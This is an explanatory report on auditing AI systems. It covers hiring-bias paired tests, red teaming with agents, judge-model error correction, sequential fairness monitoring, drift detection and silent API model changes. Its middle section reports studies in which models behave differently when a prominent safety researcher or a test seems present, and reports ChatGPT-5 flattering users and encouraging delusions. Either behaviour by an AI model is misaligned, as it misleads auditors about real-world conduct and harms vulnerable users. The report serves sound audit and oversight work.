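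Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training to improve the models' behaviour caused it. However, their study's only evidence for the earlier direction comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model they tested from before 2024.

The gap between groups can also hide how often a name matters. One of the newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it accepted only the Black applicant in about 2,180 pairs and only the White applicant in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, even though each one would affect an applicant. Some of them may be random variation, which an auditor could measure by sending each prompt twice.

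### How realistic context changed the result

The models in that study saw a few facts about each job and had to answer in one word. A real employer's prompt would probably contain much more. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the extra text matters. They put different names on information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

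With a simple prompt, four models with downloadable weights accepted Black and White applicants at rates that differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the text from Meta's page, all four favoured Black applicants, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

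Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's page explained the direction of the gap, but the gap remained about as large after they removed them.

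Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem either. In one setting, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned either trait. An auditor reading the explanations one at a time would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting an applicant.

Realistic context therefore changed the result by more than most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured with bare prompts. The 11-point figure isn't an estimate for current hiring products, since developers have replaced these models and the prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions. But a model that passes a simple paired test may fail once an employer adds its own text, so auditors of hiring products should test with the employer's actual prompt.

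### Which detail to change

Auditors usually signal race or sex with a name, but they could also use pronouns, a club membership or a direct statement. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. That study used 14.8 million prompts, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and the choice of signal affected both the direction and the size of the apparent bias.

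A pair can also differ in more than the auditor intended. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary in two recruiting roles. The men's versions received average estimates about 1% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role.

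The versions differed in stereotyped wording as well as in names. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés with four of the models. The wording associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Without this second experiment, a reader could easily have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

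The salary result is also in the opposite direction from the interview result, where most of the newer models favoured women. The two studies used different prompts and partly different models, so the type of decision may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, an employer that uses one model both to choose applicants and to suggest their pay would need a separate test for each task.

Removing names from résumés reduces bias in some cases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study with Japanese résumés, found that deleting the name eliminated nearly all of the models' preference for women, whereas instructing the models to be fair did not. But Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured applicants from historically Black colleges when the résumés had no names, a preference that an auditor who tests only names would miss.

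### Red teaming by people

In red teaming, people look for failures that question sets and paired prompts miss because nobody thought to test for them. The organiser sets out which harms are in scope, which version of the system to test and what the testers may do. Each tester then starts a conversation, reads the answer and decides what to try next. The testers save their transcripts, and somebody decides which ones show a failure.

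Organisers of external tests can recruit experts or ordinary users. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. It also cites research in which everyday users found failures that experts had missed, particularly ones that occur only in specific circumstances.

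A single transcript of dangerous medical advice disproves a claim that a chatbot never gives it. But even a thousand transcripts don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts they expect to work and abandon approaches that don't. If 5% of their attempts succeed, that figure depends on their skill, how much time they had and which harms they looked for. If none succeed, a more experienced team might still find a way. Nor can the rule of three put an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use, because the attempts were neither independent nor a sample of what users do.

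The auditor can estimate how often a single finding recurs by running the same prompt repeatedly. If the model fails in 3 of 50 new runs, the failure rate for that prompt is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. The developer can later use the same prompt to check a repair. A clean result shows that the repair works for that prompt, but a different wording might still cause the failure.

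There are three main reasons for giving part of the testing to other models. People can try only a small fraction of what a user could type. Many companies lack the money or expertise for serious testing, and inventing or reading harmful material can distress human testers.

### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

A language model can write test prompts, continue a conversation and grade the result with little supervision, so it can make far more attempts than a human team could. But Park and colleagues note that automated testers tend to miss harms specific to one field and may have the same blind spots as the model they test.

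Park and colleagues designed a system that divides tasks between agents and people, and tried it on a shopping chatbot. One agent suggests test prompts, which the human auditor can use, edit or ignore. The auditor alone reads the chatbot's answers and decides how to continue. Afterwards, a second agent flags possible failures and a third drafts a report, and the auditor makes the final decision on both. A fourth agent groups the finished reports without human review, and the company's staff decide which findings matter.

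In the main experiment, 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, had 12 minutes to find failures with the first three agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first. The average student's success rate was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. In total, 11 of 248 attempts succeeded without the agents and 51 of 310 with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

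The agents' suggestions also raised the average number of different approaches per student from 2.5 to 3.3, although the students as a group had already tried every approach without help. Some students found the suggestions useful only until they had an idea of their own, and a few noticed that they had begun to imitate the suggestions.

The success rates are less certain than they look, because the students decided whether their own attacks had succeeded. Students using the agents saw a second opinion on the screen while deciding. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without the agents. Some of the increase in successes may therefore come from students judging similar answers more harshly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations again without knowing which version produced them.

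The flagging agent was also a poor guide to what the students considered a success. It reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. Yet they chose the same category of failure as the agent in 96% of the flagged exchanges. The students had the final say over each report, but they submitted 150 of 160 drafts without changing a word.

These results suggest that agents are more useful for proposing tests than for judging them. When an agent proposes a prompt, a person still has to read the chatbot's answer, but they can accept a finished verdict or report without much thought. An auditor who wants an independent human judgement should get it before showing anyone the agent's judgement.

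Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The evaluators wanted to know what the tests had covered and to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted to check the auditing agents themselves, since an outdated agent could make a shopping chatbot look safer than it is.

### Correcting a judge model's errors

An auditor who uses a judge model to grade thousands of answers needs to know how often the judge is wrong. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it leaves unflagged. To measure both, the auditor has people grade a sample of the answers and compares their grades with the judge's.

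Suppose the judge flags 6% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Its flags include 90% of the real failures and 3% of the acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is *r*, then

0.06 = 0.90*r* + 0.03(1 − *r*)

which gives *r* = 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. In 10,000 answers, there would be about 345 real failures, of which the judge would flag 310. It would also flag about 290 acceptable answers. Nearly half of its flags would be mistakes, even though it grades 97% of acceptable answers correctly.

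In general, the true rate is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, along with an interval that reflects the uncertainty about the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction.

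That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If the auditor estimated the specificity of 0.97 from 200 acceptable answers, its 95% interval is about 0.946 to 0.994. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.90, the true failure rate could then be from about 0.7% to 6%. With 2,000 acceptable answers, the range shrinks to about 2.6% to 4.3%. Grading more of the chatbot's answers with the same judge would barely help, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the formula becomes unstable when a judge is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

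The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on those people checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. But the checked sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

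The same problem arises when an auditor uses one judge to compare several chatbots. If the judge is more lenient towards one chatbot's style, applying the same correction to all of them will favour that chatbot. Having people grade a sample from each chatbot is safer but costs more.

### When a system behaves differently in a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In the best-known case where this was false, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of installing software in diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

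Volkswagen wrote its software on purpose, but a language model could cause a similar problem without anybody intending it, because it responds to everything in its input, including signs of who is asking and why. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published in August 2026 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, examined whether models behave differently when they appear to be talking to a particular person.

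The researchers worked mainly with Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic that can include the user's email address in the model's input. They added a short note with the user's name and work. They invented or selected 280 users in four groups of 70: prominent people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, famous people outside AI, and members of the general public. For each task, they gave the model the same set of about 100 items under every user's identity, so only the apparent identity changed.

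Sonnet 5 did three of the four tasks. It predicted how it would act in a dilemma and said how sure it was, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, and responded to requests that might be harmful. In the fourth task, Sonnet 4.6 graded another answer.

| Measure | Average change for prominent people in AI, compared with the general public |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had predicted | 1.4 percentage points lower |
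| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Share of dilemmas on which it reasoned before stating its confidence | 4.0 percentage points higher |

The average changes are small but too consistent to be chance. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller changes in the same direction, so the model seems to have responded to both the employer and the name. The largest effects came from a few individuals, mostly AI safety researchers. One of them lowered the model's confidence in its predicted actions by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. On the borderline requests, average refusal rates were similar, but some people got much more suspicious answers than others. The study found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

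Zhong and colleagues then compared the same researcher with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for the researcher in 22 models, significantly so in 16, and was not significantly higher in any. When they repeated the larger experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again had some of the largest effects, but a different person had the largest. An auditor therefore can't use one list of influential names for every model.

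The results are strong evidence that a user's identity can affect a model's behaviour, but they probably overstate how much it does so on a typical task. The researchers chose the four tasks after a pilot study and dropped several, mostly ones with clear right answers, in which identity seemed to make no difference. Another reason for caution about the effect sizes is that three of the measures are things the model reported or graded, not consequential actions.

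In 14,066 trials with the two Claude models, a judge model found that their reasoning explicitly referred to the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and mentioned being tested in 1.5%. The researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning, so the true shares may be higher. Among the 24 models, older ones mentioned the user more often, in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Auditors can no longer assume that a model behaved normally if its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

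### What this does to an audit's conclusions

Many safety tests use invented names and companies. If a model responds differently to real ones, the results may not apply to the people and organisations that use it. A model might also be slightly more cautious with an auditor than with a customer if it recognises a safety organisation's email address on the auditor's account. If the same account runs the judge model, it might also grade more harshly.

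A related problem may arise in tests that insert replies the model never wrote, to see how it continues from them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that these tests could lose their validity if the model recognises the insertion and acts on it.

An average shift of one or two points could matter a great deal for rare failures, though it would hardly matter to an auditor measuring an error rate of 20%. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of real conversations but in only 1 in 10,000 that look like tests. A test of 3,000 prompts would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing. In that case, the auditor would report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Adding more prompts of the same kind would tend to move the bound even further below the true rate.

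An auditor can check for this with another paired test, in which the two prompts ask for the same thing but one looks more like a test. The auditor can also vary the apparent user, as Zhong and colleagues did. If the answers differ, clean results from the prompt that looks more like a test deserve little weight. If they don't, that is some reassurance, though the model may be responding to a sign of testing that both versions share.

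A difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test, either. The hiring models became biased when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic, and the added text could have caused the bias directly. With only outside access, an auditor can't easily tell which explanation is right, and may need to search the model's internals for signs of recognition. Whatever the cause, the simple prompts gave a misleading result.

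Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and also need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to be under observation. In Scientific American's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems.

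## Monitoring systems while they run

An audit result describes a system as it was during the audit. The result can become outdated when the operator installs a new version, as Waymo did before its school-bus failures. It can also become outdated when different people start using the system or when people change their behaviour in response to it.

Monitoring extends an audit by repeating a measurement while the system runs. The auditor chooses a number to track, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, decides which values are acceptable, and sets a rule for raising an alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing in general as monitoring for constraint violations under uncertainty. A constraint is a property the system should keep, such as a fairness gap below some limit. Because the data are noisy and outcomes may arrive late, the auditor estimates the risk of a violation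 and intervenes when it is too high.

This is a position paper without experiments, and the proposal suits some systems better than others. Software can easily check a limit on an approval gap, but Vadlamani and colleagues admit that much safety research still assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it, which isn't a constraint anyone can monitor. They also point out that operators have to repair a running system quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model.

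### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a lender's software treats men and women identically, and an auditor tests each month's approvals for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 12 months is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With weekly tests over the same year, it is 93%. If the auditor instead tests all the data gathered so far each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests, and it keeps rising with further tests.

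The 5% figure applies to one test on a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. An auditor who tests repeatedly can make each test stricter than the last, for example at 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, so that the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%. By the tenth test, the level is about 0.005%, and only a very clear difference will register. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared this halving rule with uncorrected repeated tests on credit, census and insurance data. The uncorrected tests raised far too many false alarms, and the halving rule was slow to detect real gaps.

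### Betting that a system is unfair

Chugg and colleagues recommend a sequential test, which an auditor can check after every new observation without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the software favours men. At each step, the auditor takes one decision about a man and one about a woman, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and subtracts the woman's result from the man's to get *D*. The auditor then multiplies the stake by 1 + λ*D*, where λ sets how much of the stake to risk. With λ = 0.2, the first four pairs might go like this:

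| Pair | Man | Woman | *D* | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Rejected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Approved | −1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Rejected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

If the two approval rates are equal, *D* is 1 as often as it is −1, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. The game is then fair, and the auditor can't expect to make money. Suppose the auditor plans to quit when the stake reaches 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the average final stake would be more than 1, since the stake can never be negative. That is impossible in a fair game, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the auditor plays and however often they look. For a 1% error rate, the auditor would wait until the stake reached 100.

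If the software does favour men, the stake tends to grow. With approval rates of 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, only the man is approved in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs, and only the woman in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Because the gains and losses multiply, the growth rate is an average of logarithms:

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0101 per pair

The stake has to grow from 1 to 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so detection takes roughly 300 pairs. By chance, about one audit in ten would finish within 100 pairs or so, and another one in ten would need more than 600. Being able to look at any time also makes the auditor less likely to detect the gap by a given point. With an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 300 pairs, the auditor would detect this gap about 80% of the time, whereas with the bet, the auditor would have detected it by then in a little under two-thirds of audits.

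A λ of 0.2 is the best choice for these approval rates. With a λ of 0.05, detection would take about 680 pairs. With 0.5, losses would outweigh gains and the stake would tend to shrink, even though the software is unfair. An auditor doesn't know the gap in approval rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues recalculate λ after each pair from the results so far. λ starts at zero and can become negative, which is a bet that the software favours women. The 5% guarantee holds as long as the auditor fixes λ before seeing the next pair.

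Small gaps take much longer to detect. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.45, the test would need about 1,200 pairs even with the best λ, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. A regulator may also tolerate small differences. To test whether a gap exceeds 5 percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from *D* before each bet and runs a second series of bets in the opposite direction. The threshold for each series then rises from 20 to 40 to keep the total error rate at 5%. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this test would need about 1,450 pairs.

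### When the system changes partway through

A long period in which nothing is wrong can also make a bet slower to detect a later problem. If the software approves half of each group for 300 pairs, an auditor who keeps λ at 0.2 will typically see the stake fall to about 0.05. If the software then starts favouring men, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to bring the stake back to 1, and another 300 to reach 20.

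Adjusting λ helps, because it stays near zero while there is no sign of a gap. Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and their test still outperformed the repeated conventional tests. However, the test is guaranteed to eventually detect a gap only if the gap persists, so it may miss one that opens for a week and then closes.

Another solution is to start a new bet at every observation and add up the stakes, so that one bet begins at about the time of the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to generated text. Its guarantee is different, because a false alarm will eventually occur, though with an alarm threshold of 1,000 it will take at least 1,000 observations on average. An operator that monitors a system for years should therefore expect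 some false alarms and decide beforehand who will investigate them.

### Clearing a system as well as catching it

A stake that never reaches 20 doesn't show that the software is fair, since the auditor may have too little data. In June 2026 Pitsiorlas and colleagues published a sequential test that can find software either fair or unfair. After each query, it compares the best explanation of the data in which the gap is within the regulator's limit with the best one in which the gap exceeds it. The test stops when one explanation fits the data sufficiently better than the other, or ends without a verdict after 4,000 queries.

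They tried it on software that predicts high incomes from US census data, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. The auditor needed an average of 191 queries when the true gap was about 17 points, and 2,349 when it was about 9. If the auditor could see the model's raw internal scores as well as its decisions, these averages fell to 77 and 708. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of seeing the scores, because a gap in raw scores isn't quite the same as a gap in decisions.

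Stopping early made the verdicts less dependable. For the 9-point gap, the sequential test reached the right verdict in 15 of 20 runs and no verdict in the other five, while an ordinary test on all 4,000 cases was right every time. When the comparison was limited to men and women who really did have high incomes, one model had a gap of 7.5 points, and the sequential test detected it in only four of 20 runs. The test never wrongly cleared that model, but its stopping thresholds come from a simpler kind of test and carry no exact guarantee. An auditor who has to defend a finding of discrimination in court would be better off with the betting test.

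### What monitoring can establish about the future

None of these tests can show that a system will stay fair. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) use sequences of coin tosses whose odds may change over time to work out how much a monitor can determine. To find the share of applicants a lender has approved so far, the monitor only has to keep a running average, which is exact and requires no assumptions about the environment.

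Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can determine the approval rate over an infinite run without assumptions. Software that rejects everyone up to some unknown point and approves everyone afterwards has a long-run approval rate of 100%. But until the switch, its record is identical to that of software that rejects everyone forever, so no amount of past data can distinguish the two.

A monitoring report covers only the decisions already made unless the auditor makes an assumption about future ones, for example that the approval rate is constant. This may be reasonable for a fixed version of the software and a stable group of applicants, but it is a poor assumption for a model that the operator retrains every few weeks. The report should state any such assumption.

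### Measuring drift in generated text

To monitor a chatbot, an auditor first has to turn its text into numbers, because it has no approval rate to track. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general approach of summarising the system's activity as a series of scores, such as a judge model's grades, and watching for a lasting change. A more sensitive alarm reacts sooner to a real change but also goes off more often when nothing has changed.

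*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure for comparing two versions of a system. The operator sends both versions the same requests and calculates the share for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. This catches changes that an average would hide. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version refuses 50 that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused. The refusal rate stays the same, but the measure is 10%. The measure can't detect when an answer becomes wrong, because the outcome is still an answer, so the operator has to check correctness separately.

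Two runs of the same version can also differ, because sampling varies the output. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a question to the same version changed the answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A measured change of 5% might therefore be only noise. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to measure the noise, and then testing a model deliberately altered by a known amount to find how large a change the test can detect.

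Kaplan applied this method to two small models after training them further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the new training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a monitor that tests only the default setting could miss a change that some customers already experience. The study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such changes, because Kaplan produced them on purpose.

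An imperfect judge model is less of a problem for detecting changes in the failure rate than for estimating the true rate. If the judge makes errors at the same rates before and after an update, most of its bias cancels out in the comparison, though the measured change will be somewhat too small. For example, if a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers, a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 5% would be measured as a rise of about 1.7 points.

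All these measures require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting the monitor learn what has changed. In one version, a language model reads the texts so far and proposes yes-or-no questions that might separate recent texts from older ones. The monitor predicts that the next text will fit the recent pattern and compares it with a set of earlier texts. In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The monitor found the right question and detected the change almost as quickly as one given that question in advance. In their experiments, 30 earlier texts were enough to control false alarms, although the mathematical guarantee holds only as that number becomes large.

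They also tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on clinical notes that an AI "scribe" had drafted and doctors had edited. Suppliers often update such products without announcing it. In notes from the 60 days before and after a known update, monitors that learned as they ran detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The questions the language model proposed helped explain the alarm by showing that the new drafts were more concise and that doctors less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant material. Many of the doctors considered this an improvement, so somebody still has to find out whether a change that sets off a drift alarm is harmful.

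### Unannounced changes of model

Many firms use a model through a provider's API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. The provider may change the model without changing its name in the API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. They then recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return with the output. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single small step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing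 methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers hourly over more than four months, some for only part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. None affected the 19 OpenAI services. Thirty-four affected models with publicly available weights, which many companies host. Users might expect these models to be the most stable, because anyone can download a fixed copy. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

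The true number is uncertain because nobody confirmed the changes. The researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change, so they may have missed some. Their method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It needs probabilities that fewer than a quarter of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. Such an alarm is best used to trigger a fuller test of the model's behaviour.

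A provider could also use a cheaper model for only some requests, a practice that *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect from the returned text alone. If a provider did this for 5% of requests at random, 24 hourly checks would have a 29% chance of all reaching the genuine model. If the model is public, the auditor can run a private copy and compare the results, but a difference wouldn't prove substitution, because honest providers choose their own sampling settings and standing instructions, usually without documenting them.

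A system's behaviour can change dramatically within months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging the delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Results for the older ChatGPT-4o were about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing caused the reversal. The name of the ChatGPT-5 API version ended in "latest", so OpenAI hadn't promised to keep it fixed, but anyone who relied on the August results in October would still have been badly misled.

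The same study found large differences between the API and the ChatGPT website. For ChatGPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website. An auditor who monitors only the API, which is much easier to automate, may therefore be monitoring a different product from the one most people use.

An odd result may have causes other than a silent update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of silent changes to the infrastructure, but ordinary sampling could explain a single failure just as well. Telling the two apart would have required repeating the request many times on each day.

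### Sampling real conversations

A model may answer customers differently from how it answers an auditor's test questions. An operator can avoid this problem by having people or a judge model grade a random sample of real conversations. The sample also includes questions that no auditor would have thought to ask.

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and an update doubles the rate to 2%. If staff grade 200 random conversations a day without mistakes, a betting test designed for exactly this change would typically need about 770 conversations, or nearly four days, to detect it. If a rarer failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, staff would need to read 200 a day for nearly a year to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once.

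Maurice Chiodo and Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt disagree about sampling. Chiodo told Krywko that he wants auditors to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking", while Steinhardt objects that random samples don't reveal new problems in advance. The disagreement matters most for unreleased models, because there are no real conversations to sample yet.

Chiodo's argument is strong for common failures. Transluce's own research found that models respond differently to different people, so a sample of real conversations measures how the model treats its actual users. Steinhardt's objection is stronger for rare and severe harms. If a model helped one user in a million to make a weapon, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, and finding it afterwards would be too late. An auditor has to look for that kind of failure with deliberate tests before release, even though the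 model may behave differently in a test.

A developer can combine the two by sending requests from real conversations to the new version before release. These requests are likely to look more natural than invented tests, but they still come from users of the old version. Long conversations are also hard to reuse, because once the new version gives a different answer, the user's next message may no longer make sense.

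Real conversations can contain medical details, passwords and other people's secrets, so even an operator's staff shouldn't read them freely. Anthropic's system *Clio* (2024) has a language model summarise each conversation first. Its instructions limit each summary to two sentences and rule out phone numbers and proper nouns, such as names and places. They also require the model to be specific about potentially harmful conversations, because vague summaries would be useless for monitoring. Staff can then study groups of similar conversations without reading the originals.

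The two instructions can conflict, since a specific description of an unusual situation may identify someone even without a name. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of groups of conversations for leaks of private information. An operator could run a similar check by planting invented personal details in some conversations and searching the summaries for them.

Summaries are also better evidence of what people ask than of whether the answers were right. A summary like "The user asked about the conditions for a loan" can omit that the chatbot quoted the wrong interest rate. To find such errors, somebody has to compare the full answer with the bank's documents. Kirgis and colleagues note that independent evaluators can't see the conversations, so they have to take companies' published reports on real use at face value.

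### How quickly an alarm can stop harm

Little published data exists on how long operators take to stop a failing system, so the best evidence comes from incidents. The delay consists of the time until somebody notices the failure and the time from then until the system stops.

Decision systems can produce evidence quickly. A fraud screen that handles 100 payments a second makes 600 decisions, as many as the lending example needed, in six seconds. A sudden jump in blocked payments would therefore be obvious almost at once. Determining whether the blocks were mistakes is much harder, and so is detecting a rise in missed fraud, which becomes visible only when cardholders dispute payments weeks later.

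A person is usually too slow to act on an alarm from a fast system. Knight Capital's system made roughly 90,000 trades in each minute that engineers spent looking for the cause of its malfunction. A fast system needs a limit that halts it automatically, with people deciding afterwards whether to restart it. Stopping can also cause harm, since a payment network that shuts down for a false alarm declines everybody's purchases. An operator may therefore prefer to switch to an older version or a simple rule instead of shutting down.

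Cano and colleagues study a more precise kind of automatic control, an "enforcer" that overwrites individual decisions to keep a rate within set limits. It works best when it runs from the start, because an average over many decisions changes slowly. If a lender has approved 4,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and has to reach 45%, the enforcer would have to approve the next 910 in a row, whether or not they could repay. Correcting an average makes no sense for a car's brakes. An alarm raised after one car has misjudged a situation is too late for that car, but the operator can use it to keep the rest of the fleet away from similar roads.

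Problems with chatbots usually take longer to notice. In the sampling example, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would give about 40,000 additional wrong answers before the alarm went off. The operator then has to find the cause. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, and the faulty instructions for Grok were active for 16 hours. A filter can block a single bad answer before anyone reads it, but only if the operator already knows what to look for. A bank that uses another company's model can't go back to the old version if the provider no longer offers it.

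A chatbot's operator can sometimes correct wrong advice in time, because a customer who was misinformed about a loan, for example, may not act on it for days. The bank can still send a correction if it knows who received the advice. It can't identify those customers from summaries without names, so it would need to keep the original conversations, or a protected link to them, long enough to warn the people affected.

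## Examining code, weights and training data

Monitoring can show that a system's behaviour has changed, but finding out why usually requires access to its internals. An auditor who has a decision system's code, stored inputs and old versions can often work out how it reached a particular decision. Access to a generative model's weights and training data lets an auditor look for behaviour that doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, though the results are harder to interpret.

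### Replaying a decision

If a cardholder complains that a fraud screen wrongly blocked a payment in March, an auditor can replay the decision in five steps:

1. Retrieve the inputs as they stood at that moment.
2. Retrieve the version of the model that was running, and compare its digital fingerprint with the one in the log to confirm that nobody has altered the file.
3. Retrieve the threshold and any other rules then in force.
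4. Run the inputs through the model and compare the new score with the logged one.
5. Apply the threshold and rules, and compare the result with what happened to the payment.

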